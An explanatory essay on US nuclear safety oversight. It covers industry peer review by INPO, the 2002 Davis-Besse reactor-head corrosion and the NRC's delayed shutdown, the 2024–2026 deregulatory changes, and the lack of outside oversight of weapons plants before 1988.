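In December 1979 the power companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO sends a team, including staff from other companies, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and grades it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives of the other companies hear them, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The companies had a selfish reason to accept this, since an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others.

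INPO can't revoke a licence, and it worked best alongside a regulator that could. In 1987 the NRC found control room staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and ordered it to shut down. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, that was the only such order against an operating power plant in the NRC's first 28 years. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. After the NRC's order, it took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

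The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) fits poorly with a simple theory of separation, because it belongs entirely to the companies that profit from nuclear power. But the plant being judged doesn't control INPO's findings and isn't its only funder, and the other owners lose money if INPO is too lenient. INPO therefore has some of the advantages of independence from the individual plant, but it is not independent of the industry.

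### The record in numbers

Official figures show a large improvement, especially between the early 1980s and about 2000. The NRC says the average number of significant events per reactor has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years. Radiation doses to workers have also fallen steadily. The combined dose to an average reactor's workforce dropped by roughly 90% between the early 1980s and the 2010s.

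Unplanned shutdowns are the easiest measure to follow. A reactor shuts itself down automatically, or "scrams", when its instruments detect a possible safety problem. In the early 1980s an average reactor did this several times a year. NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* has yearly averages for the decade to 2008, along with the number of times that safety systems started up to deal with a problem:

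| Fiscal year | Automatic scrams per reactor | Safety-system activations per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 2002 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2003 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2006 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2008 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Both rates roughly halved over the decade, despite a jump in 2003. Part of that jump came from the August blackout, when the failure of the north-eastern power grid caused nine American reactors to scram, so scram counts partly reflect events that plant owners don't control. The numbers are also small enough that a few bad weeks could noticeably change the average. In fiscal 2007, there were about 25 safety-system activations among some 104 reactors.

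Progress on scrams has slowed since then. Dean (2016) reported no statistically significant worsening in industry safety performance in *Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program*. NukeWorker, a website for people in the industry, lists 464 automatic scrams from 2011 to about mid-2026 in its unofficial count, *Operating Reactor Scrams*. That is about thirty a year, or 0.3 per reactor, almost exactly the 2008 rate.

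Plants also ran much more of the time. The average plant's capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it actually produces, rose from a little over half in 1980 to around nine-tenths in the early 2000s and has stayed near that level since. Capacity factor measures business performance more than safety, but the two overlap because an equipment failure, such as a broken pump, can both interrupt production and be the first step of an accident. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, a paper from the industry's lobbying organisation, links better equipment and fewer breakdowns to a lower estimated risk of damage to the reactor core.

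None of this isolates the effect of the 1974 law. No reactors stayed under the AEC for comparison, and the NRC's usual charts begin in 1985, ten years after the split. Over the same period, the NRC rewrote its rules, INPO began its inspections, operators trained on simulators, and engineers gained decades of experience with the same machines. Competition in electricity markets, which spread in the 1990s, gave many owners a stronger reason to avoid breakdowns, since they earned money only when their plants ran. The timing suggests that the Three Mile Island accident did more to improve safety than the reorganisation did. The trend lines can't show whether an independent regulator responded to the accident more thoroughly than the AEC would have, though this seems likely given how the AEC handled the emergency cooling tests.

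The indicators also miss some kinds of danger. NRC staff acknowledge that the indicators track "known conditions and issues" and are limited in what they can detect. In fiscal 2002, when workers found a hole in the top of the reactor at Davis-Besse, the rate of safety-system activations was lower than in any of the previous three years.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant is on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. Its reactor sits in a steel vessel under an 80-ton, six-inch-thick lid called the reactor head. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water in the vessel is at about 2,000 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Boric acid doesn't harm the head when dry, but it corrodes carbon steel quickly when wet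 and concentrated.

In March 2002, with the Davis-Besse plant shut down, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor vessel head when it tipped against its neighbour. Sound steel would have held it upright. After clearing away about 900 pounds of boric acid, they found a hole the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the full thickness of the head's carbon steel, and only a thin stainless-steel lining kept the water in. The lining was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the emergency systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

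The corrosion had been going on for at least four years, and the NRC's inspectors had seen many of the signs. Leakage from an unidentified source had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC allowed up to one gallon, so the increase triggered no action. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. Boric acid disabled the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters also collected rust particles. A company official recalled showing one of the two resident inspectors a report in 2000 with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector did not remember it, but said he would not have thought the deposits important anyway.

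GAO attributes the missed signs mostly to ignorance and poor communication. The inspectors did not know that boric acid and rust could be signs of a corroding head. Specialists at headquarters might have known, but nobody told them what the inspectors had seen. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and gave it only green ratings, the best of four colours, from 2000 until the discovery. For parts of this period, the regional office had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse. In 1999, to save effort, the NRC had also abolished the office that looked for patterns in operating faults, which it had created as one of its main reforms after Three Mile Island.

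Other countries had taken the problem more seriously. After cracks appeared in nozzles made of the same alloy, France required thorough inspections at every refuelling, and Japan replaced the reactor heads it considered most vulnerable before finding any cracks in them. The NRC had concluded in 1994 that leaking coolant could corrode a reactor head. But it expected the corrosion to take at least six to nine years to become dangerous, and did not treat the matter as urgent.

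### The decision to delay the shutdown

In spring 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles in the reactor vessel head. Such a crack could let the pressure inside the vessel shoot a nozzle out of the head. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Only the owners of Davis-Besse and one other of the most vulnerable reactors asked for more time. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

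NRC staff were sceptical. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In September the staff found that the plant met only one of the agency's five tests for allowing a change to a reactor's licence. In November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut it down. They believed that ordering a shutdown for breaking the rule against leaks required direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get while the plant was running, so they based the draft on a potentially hazardous condition instead.

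At the end of the month, NRC officials told FirstEnergy about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day the company offered to shut down by 16 February, to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand. One NRC official described these measures as "window dressing". Staff did think the operator would help, but later learned that he would also have other duties. Within days the NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order.

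The NRC had also estimated the chance that a nozzle would crack and cause a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that this would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 per year, which roughly doubled the plant's normal estimated risk of core damage. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC calculated an added risk of about 1 in 200,000. (Scaling the yearly figure to seven weeks gives a somewhat higher risk, about 1 in 140,000.) The NRC's estimate was ten times the maximum of 1 in 2 million suggested in its own guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules.

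Even that number was probably too low. Three engineering professors who advised GAO pointed out that the NRC had left corrosion out of the calculation. They also thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was doubtful. NRC officials replied that the delay was short and that they had accepted greater risks at other plants. They did not write down their reasoning when they made the decision, and they did not send FirstEnergy an explanation until a year later.

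### Capture or deception?

Political scientists call a regulator "captured" when it begins to serve the interests of the industry it is supposed to regulate. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so Davis-Besse is a good test of whether removing that duty is enough to prevent capture.

In December 2002, Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, found that the delay in shutting the reactor down for inspection was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" of an early shutdown on the plant's owner. He identified a possible source of that desire in one of the NRC's official performance goals, which was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. He judged that the delay was consistent with that goal but contrary to the purpose of the inspections. He also thought the agency had informally come to require absolute proof of danger before closing a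 plant, when the legal test was only whether it had reasonable assurance of safety.

The commissioners rejected almost all of this. In his reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), NRC chairman Richard Meserve called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff considered costs only after satisfying themselves about safety, and that the relevant experts had unanimously agreed that waiting until February posed no significant safety concern. The inspection had found cracks of about the size they predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, and he thought it was unfair to judge the decision by it. He conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's promises better.

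GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the agency's denial, so it could not settle the dispute about motive. Its interviews suggest that the NRC's staff were less united than Meserve implied. One official told GAO that he had favoured ordering the shutdown, because the data were too poor to show that a nozzle was unlikely to fail. Some staff worried about running the reactor into February, though none told managers that the cracks were bad enough to make it unsafe.

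Another explanation, which neither Bell nor Meserve had in full, was that FirstEnergy's employees had lied. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant was safe to run into 2002. Prosecutors said the employees claimed to have inspected parts of the head that nobody could inspect, and put misleading captions on photographs. Juries later convicted two men and acquitted a third. The NRC (2006) had already fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history.

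The lies help explain why the staff thought the head was in better condition than it was, but they don't fully excuse the decision. Even relying partly on information from FirstEnergy, the NRC estimated a risk that was too high under its own guidance. Its inspectors had also seen rust and boric acid. The simplest reading is that the staff asked for much stronger evidence to close a plant than to leave it open, without thinking they were trading safety for money. That habit favours the owner even if nobody intends it to. The companies also pay most of the NRC's costs, $546 million of its $626 million budget in 2004, but these fees are compulsory, and nothing in the case suggests that FirstEnergy used them as leverage.

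Davis-Besse resembles the Fermi permit of 1956, but the two agencies defended themselves differently. An AEC commissioner had argued that waiting might delay an important program, while in 2003 the NRC's commissioners insisted that the owner's costs had not driven the decision. After separation, the NRC could no longer defend the AEC's argument, but the pressure behind it remained. The inspector general, GAO and federal prosecutors exposed what had happened, and all three could have investigated a combined agency too.

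Afterwards, the NRC required plants to inspect their reactor heads more thoroughly, trained inspectors about boric acid, and in 2004 set up a new program to collect and study operating faults, much like the office it had closed five years earlier. It also began to look for signs of a weak "safety culture", in which a plant's managers put production ahead of safety. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, notes that a senior NRC official had acknowledged an "institutional failure" in the agency's oversight of the plant in 2000.

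The NRC rejected some of the most difficult recommendations. GAO wanted specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, and a way to identify plants whose approach to safety was getting worse. The NRC said that it already had enough guidance and that the second proposal would draw it into managing the plants. It also rejected its own task force's recommendation to review how companies weigh costs when deciding on repairs. For more than ten years, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost.

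The results by 2010 were mixed. That year, during an inspection that the NRC now required, workers at Davis-Besse found new cracks in the nozzles of the replacement reactor vessel head. If the cracks had gone unnoticed, the damage could have developed as it had in 2002, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). But the Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed the NRC's 14 special inspections of 2010 and concluded that many of the incidents that prompted them happened because owners, and often the NRC, had tolerated problems they already knew about. Most critics on the industry's side complain instead that the NRC has been far too cautious.

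## Did the independent regulator hold nuclear power back, and is the split being reversed?

The NRC has made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it is probably not the main reason the United States has built so few since the 1970s. The 1974 split is still law, though Congress and President Donald Trump have weakened it since 2024. The NRC must now consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers, its members can no longer count on serving out their terms, and DOE has begun approving privately built test reactors itself.

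### The charge of over-caution

A safety regulator can err by approving a dangerous reactor or by delaying or refusing a safe one. An accident leads to an evacuation, an inquiry and dismissals. When a plant isn't built, a utility burns coal or gas instead, and nobody traces the resulting deaths from air pollution back to the regulator. Critics of the NRC argue that officials who are held accountable only for accidents will keep asking for more analysis, however capable and well-meaning they are.

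That habit could do great harm. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power had given it a reason to consider the harm a delay would do. The 1974 law removed that reason without replacing it.

The argument that the regulator held nuclear power back fits new reactors better than old ones. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires, but may consider it for anything beyond that. Under the agency's "backfit" rule, staff who want to impose most kinds of new requirement on an existing plant must show a substantial safety gain that justifies the expense. At Davis-Besse in 2001 the staff were, if anything, too reluctant to impose a cost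 on the owner. Complaints that the NRC is too lenient and that it is too strict can both be true, because an agency that wants strong evidence before it changes anything will be slow to close a running plant and slow to license a new one, which favors existing owners over newcomers.

### The licensing record

Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, cites reactor numbers to support the charge that the NRC held nuclear power back. By its count, the government authorised the construction of 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

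The count is based on construction permits, so it leaves out the fifty or so reactors that the NRC licensed to operate after Three Mile Island. Orders for new reactors also collapsed too early for the NRC to have been the cause. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the NRC's first year, and they later cancelled every order they had placed after 1973. The AEC's stricter rules in its last years may have contributed to the collapse.

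Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen large new reactors, but utilities finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They abandoned two half-built in South Carolina and never started the other ten.

The reviews were long. Vogtle's took almost four years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its first design for the NRC, whose review then took about three and a half years. The NRC approved the design in 2020, but NuScale's first customer, a Utah-based group of town utilities, pulled out in 2023 after the expected price of the power rose by about half. Completed reviews probably understate the problem, since the prospect of waiting several years may stop investor-funded start-ups from applying at all.

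The NRC was also slow to modernise its rules. In 2019 Congress told it to write a licensing framework suited to newer kinds of reactor. The framework, Part 53, took more than five years, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, although it arrived well before the 2027 deadline. It was the agency's first new reactor licensing framework since 1989.

In the order, Trump also accuses the NRC of charging by the hour on "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". This is the weakest part of the case. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of it from the industry, so billing applicants for more hours lowers what operating plants are charged without raising the total. Hourly billing does make the cost of a review hard for applicants to predict, and the bills arrive before the company has anything to sell.

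### What drove up the cost

Writers on both sides of the nuclear debate have agreed that regulation raised costs. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, wrote in 1990 that constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, on top of inflation. Builders had to tear out finished work to meet requirements introduced during construction. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst and critic of the industry, calculated in 1981 that the real cost of nuclear plants per unit of capacity had risen by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978. He also attributed much of the rise to regulation, but thought the regulators were responding to real hazards that emerged as the industry built more and larger reactors.

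Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues made the most careful attempt to divide up the blame in a 2020 item-by-item analysis of American plant costs. They found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. On recent projects, labour was up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected. These results don't rule out the NRC as a cause of the soft costs, because some of the extra engineers and supervisors were there to satisfy it.

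Other causes had nothing to do with reactor safety. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year until 1973, then slowed sharply, and utilities didn't need the plants they had ordered. Interest rates rose to record levels around 1980, which was ruinous for a project that earned nothing for ten years. When utilities came back to nuclear power in the 2000s, cheap shale gas undercut it. The average American natural gas price fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012.

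Regulation and construction problems both contributed to the delays and cost overruns at Vogtle. The two reactors were finished seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The NRC had forced a redesign of the reactor's outer shield building in 2009. But the builders also started work before the detailed design was finished and received faulty prefabricated sections, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

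No study can assign regulation a fixed share of the blame, because the causes multiply each other's effects. A rule that adds a year to construction raises a plant's cost far more when the interest rate is 15 percent than when it is 3 percent. Regulation was probably one of the larger causes of trouble for plants that were half-built when the rules changed after Three Mile Island. It is much harder to blame regulation for the reactors that utilities cancelled before the accident, or for the ten that received licenses but that utilities never began building.

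### The ADVANCE Act

Congress responded to the complaint with the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2 and President Joe Biden signed in July 2024. The act cut the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and set deadlines for some applications. It also required the NRC to add to its mission statement a duty to license and regulate in a way that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

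The NRC adopted the new mission statement in January 2025. It still commits the agency to protecting public health and safety, but adds that the agency does so by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Senator Edward Markey, one of the two senators who voted against the act, objected that the commission's duty was "to regulate, not facilitate". His objection seems too harsh on the act itself, because the word "unnecessarily" leaves the NRC free to impose any limit that safety requires, and a mission statement doesn't change the legal test for a licence.

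### Executive Order 14300

Trump went further. According to the Federal Register text, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He attributes this mission to Congress, although the ADVANCE Act asked only for the removal of unnecessary limits. He also faults the NRC for not "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy", which is close to the job Congress took away from the regulators in 1974. The agency must now consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security as well as safety. If it weighed those benefits in deciding what counts as adequate protection, it would probably conflict with the 1987 court ruling.

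The order sets a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. Its main instructions to the NRC are these:

- Decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. Caps on hourly fees enforce the deadlines, and the clock should stop only if the applicant is at fault.
- Cut staff, although the offices that license new reactors may grow.
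- Reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law allows.
- Reconsider the scientific model behind the radiation rules.
- Make it harder to demand design changes once construction has started.
- Create a fast path for designs that DOE or the Pentagon has already tested.
- Rewrite the agency's regulations, with final versions due within 18 months, by 23 November 2026.

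Deadlines of this kind may be achievable. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. It took them about 18 months instead of the 27 they had first scheduled.

The NRC has been rewriting its rules on a very large scale. In March 2026 it planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July and thought it was on target to meet its November deadline (*NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, Nuclear News, 2026). One proposal on reactor licensing ran to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). But another broad package on licensing and oversight was still only a proposal on 11 September, ten weeks before the deadline, according to Newsroom America, a site that republishes government announcements.

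Two of the finished changes trim safeguards that Congress added in 1957 after the dispute over the Fermi reactor, including a public hearing on every reactor application. In April, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for these hearings. Another rule, in October, covers hearings on contested applications. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most contested hearings should now finish in about a year, whereas they often took several. They will start before the staff finish their technical review, which saves months but may leave opponents arguing over an unfinished analysis.

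The other safeguard was review by the Advisory Committee. Under a rule the NRC announced in November 2026, the committee will concentrate on designs and issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", a phrase taken from Trump's order. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). There is a reasonable case for not using scarce experts to review repeated copies of a familiar reactor. But someone has to decide what counts as novel, and a problem can look routine for years, as corrosion at Davis-Besse did.

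Under a separate order of February 2025, independent agencies must also send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office. The office reviews each rule before public comment and again before it becomes final, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports advanced reactors. These reviews can slow deregulation too. By 1 September, one minor rule, about credit ratings, had been waiting for 358 days.

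### The radiation rules

The NRC has long assumed that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to the dose. This assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, underlies the principle that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already under the legal limit. The AEC's 1971 design targets, which followed its dispute with Gofman and Tamplin, were an early version of ALARA.

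In the order, Trump says the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to absurd results, such as making plants guard against doses below natural levels. But Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that below a few hundred millirem it is very hard to tell cancers caused by radiation from all the others. This makes it equally difficult to prove that the model is right at low doses and that a safe threshold exists. In 2021, the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the model.

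In mid-2026 the agency proposed to drop ALARA but keep the existing dose limits. Operators would instead take specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. "We're just removing the ambiguity," chairman Ho Nieh told reporters (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). He expected little change at existing plants and faster progress for designers of small reactors. Actual doses are probably still far below the limits, as they were under the AEC, but without ALARA operators would have less obligation to keep them there.

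### Reactors that the Energy Department approves

On the same day in May 2025 Trump signed a second order, which allowed some private reactors to be built without NRC approval. DOE, like the AEC before it, can run its own research reactors without an NRC licence. The order extended this authority to cover privately designed, funded and built test reactors, including those outside the national laboratories. A company submits its safety analysis to DOE, and DOE decides whether the reactor may start. The order set a target of at least three reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. In August 2025 DOE selected eleven projects from ten companies.

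DOE's legal basis for authorizing the new reactors itself is open to argument. When Congress split the AEC, it gave the NRC authority over most of the energy agency's new demonstration reactors if they were meant to show that a design suited commercial use. DOE treats the new projects as research and testing, but the companies plainly hope to sell these reactors, and the NRC's October 2026 rule notice refers to DOE's "authorizations of demonstration reactors" as evidence for commercial licences.

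DOE has also relaxed the standards it applies. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its internal safety and security orders for the program, cutting about two-thirds of their pages, and had shared them with the companies before the public could see them. DOE replied that cutting unnecessary rules would help innovation without endangering safety. McDermott notes that DOE has already stopped using ALARA, while the NRC was still only proposing to do so.

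A company that wants to sell power still needs the NRC's approval. Under Trump's order, the NRC was to focus "solely" on new risks from commercial use when it reviewed a design that DOE or the Pentagon had tested. In 2025 E&E News reported that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had told NRC leaders they would be expected to "rubber stamp" such designs. The final rule is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants may use DOE's analyses and test data, but they must still show that they meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one.

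One department again handles both promotion and approval for the test reactors. DOE picks the companies, works to a deadline the president has set, writes the safety rules and decides whether each reactor meets them. The AEC was in much the same position over the Fermi permit in 1956. Less is at stake this time because most of these reactors are far smaller than the Fermi plant and hold much less radioactive material. Whether the arrangement spreads to commercial reactors depends on how closely NRC reviewers, who have an 18-month deadline, examine DOE's work.

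### Who can dismiss a commissioner

On 13 June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said the president had dismissed him without cause, contrary to law and long practice. Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned a few weeks later, leaving the commission with three members, the minimum needed to make decisions. That September the two remaining Democrats, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, told a Senate committee that they could be dismissed too.

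The commission was back to five members in early 2026, with Nieh as chairman alongside Crowell, Marzano and two Republicans, David Wright and Douglas Weaver. Nieh had worked for both the NRC and a nuclear utility.

Hanson's dismissal looked unlawful under a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, but a year later the Supreme Court overturned that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court upheld Trump's right to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission, as he had done in March 2025, telling them that their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it kept the limits on dismissing governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which the NRC lacks.

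Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that an agency free of the president tends to fall under the influence of Congress. The AEC's history supports his argument, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pushed it for years to speed up reactor building. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that losing the protection against dismissal at will undermines the rest of a commission's design. For example, the law allows no more than three of the NRC's five members to come from one party, but a president who can dismiss members at will could remove everyone from the other party.

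The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring more than a bare majority for certain decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. It also mentions that the Senate could deny a commission its quorum, though at the NRC that would stop the commissioners from approving anything.

### The reformers' case and the critics' case

Reformers see these changes as correcting a mistake. They argue that energy and safety both matter to the public, so someone has to weigh them against each other, and an elected president is a better judge than five commissioners whom few voters know. Republicans welcomed *Slaughter* on these grounds, according to the ABA Journal. Reformers add that nobody has told the NRC to license an unsafe reactor. They say that its dose limits remain in place, that applicants still have to prove their case, and that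 a fixed deadline only forces officials to decide.

Critics reply that a regulator usually fails by settling for a little less evidence because someone important is waiting, as the AEC did with the Fermi permit and the NRC did at Davis-Besse, rather than by openly approving something dangerous. An 18-month limit that almost never pauses makes it hard to delay an approval, and a commissioner who does so too often can now be removed. Sotomayor quotes the 1935 court's view that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

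The critics are right that the NRC is becoming less independent, but it still has its own staff and budget, has no reactors of its own to build, and can refuse a licence. The reformers were also right to complain about delay, though the ADVANCE Act's deadlines and lower fees could have addressed much of that complaint without reducing the commissioners' independence. Dismissing a commissioner doesn't make safety reviews more efficient, and it makes voting to refuse a licence riskier for the other commissioners.

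## Why did weapons plants get no outside safety overseer until 1988?

The weapons plants had no outside overseer because they worked in secret, successive governments wanted warheads quickly, and officials believed a regulator would interfere. These reasons weakened after 1986, when the Chernobyl accident drew attention to the government's ageing production reactors and arms control talks made new plutonium less urgent. Congress then argued for more than a year about how much power to give an overseer and settled on one that could advise the Secretary of Energy but not give him orders.

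### What the 1974 split left alone

ERDA and then DOE inherited the AEC's weapons reactors, plutonium plants and waste tanks along with its production targets. Congress told both agencies to protect public health and safety but did not appoint anyone to check that they did. A National Academies committee later said that Congress had given DOE "nearly complete discretion" over how to protect the public.

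The split even reduced the outside scrutiny the weapons plants already had. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had occasionally reviewed the big production reactors, including the N Reactor at Hanford and the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. In 1975 the committee moved to the NRC, and then dealt almost entirely with commercial plants. Congress disbanded its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. After that, Offenhauer writes, several dozen committees had an occasional say in the weapons program.

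Secrecy kept most other people out. People living near Hanford had no right to the kind of hearing that opponents of commercial reactors had used against the AEC, and much of what they would have asked about was classified.

Weapons production became more urgent just as commercial plants were learning from Three Mile Island. President Carter's last defence budget began an expansion of the nuclear arsenal, which President Reagan continued. In 1981 a DOE panel under John Crawford, an engineer who had helped run the Navy's reactor program, reported that the department had not updated its instructions to match the NRC's new requirements and had no department-wide program for applying the lessons of the accident. An employee of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board later recalled that busy plants in those years concentrated on production and put off maintenance and upgrades.

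### Hanford, Fernald and Savannah River

Hanford's largest known releases came early. A later government-funded study estimated that its plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine-131 into the air, most of it before 1948. The accident at Three Mile Island released 14 or 15 curies. People downwind learned about the Hanford releases only after DOE began opening its records in February 1986.

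The other danger at Hanford was liquid waste. The site stored much of the country's most radioactive waste in underground tanks, and DOE eventually listed 67 of the 149 oldest as known or suspected leakers, with losses of about a million gallons. Robert Alvarez, an environmental activist who joined Senator John Glenn's staff in 1987, was more worried about an explosion. Chemical reactions in the tanks gave off hydrogen, which could build up if the ventilation failed, and nobody had fully analysed their contents. In 1957 a waste tank had exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium works, contaminating several hundred square miles and forcing about 11,000 people to leave.

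Fernald, in Glenn's home state of Ohio, processed uranium for the weapons program. Hearings that Glenn began in 1985 revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades. The plant could not account for another 337 tons of uranium hexafluoride, and it held about 200,000 containers of waste whose contents nobody had precisely identified.

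In *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1987), J. Dexter Peach, a senior GAO official, told the Senate that DOE had considered closing Fernald in the 1970s and so had stopped investing in it. When production goals rose in the early 1980s, the plant had to meet them with obsolete equipment. DOE's own documents showed that its managers put production ahead of workers' safety and health.

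At Savannah River the main problem was emergency cooling, the same subject that had damaged the AEC in 1972. In one volume of its 1984 environmental impact statement on the site's L reactor, DOE gave an assurance that the emergency system could "cool the core completely for the most severe leak that can be hypothesized" (Department of Energy, 1984). In March 1987 GAO told the Senate that the Savannah River reactors might be unable to cool their cores in a serious accident. Du Pont, which ran them for DOE, had already reduced their power in autumn 1986, and DOE reduced it again after the National Academies' committee judged the first cut too small. By 1988 the reactors could run at only about half their design power. A Senate committee concluded that from 1979 to 1986 they had operated well above the power level at which the emergency cooling would have worked.

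The evidence from the three sites is not equally relevant to the 1974 decision. Most of Hanford's iodine escaped before the country had a nuclear regulator of any kind, so it is poor evidence about what an independent one would have prevented. Fernald's decline and the running of Savannah River's reactors at too high a power are more relevant, because both happened while the NRC was regulating civilian plants and DOE was overseeing itself. After the AEC's public hearings on emergency cooling, the same question seems very unlikely to have gone unanswered for so long at a licensed reactor.

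In 1989 James Watkins, the new Secretary of Energy, estimated that cleanup, repairs and construction across the weapons plants would cost $100 billion to $200 billion over several decades.

### Weapons reactors and commercial reactors compared

DOE's policy was that its nuclear facilities should be at least as safe as comparable commercial ones. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) shows that DOE could not tell whether they were, because it had never settled which commercial standards applied. DOE's list of relevant standards dated from 1984, and in March 1987 its safety office pointed out that the list did not include all of the 21 rules the NRC had completed since 1981. Du Pont's last detailed comparison of the Savannah River reactors with commercial criteria was in 1967.

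In 1987, DOE compared the Savannah River reactors with 55 commercial design practices and found that the reactors did not fully meet 16 of them. For example, nobody had shown that the computers controlling the backup shutdown system would survive an earthquake. Du Pont's manager for the reactors still believed they were as safe as commercial ones because the company had updated them over the years. He may have been right about some of the equipment, but the company lacked the documents to prove it.

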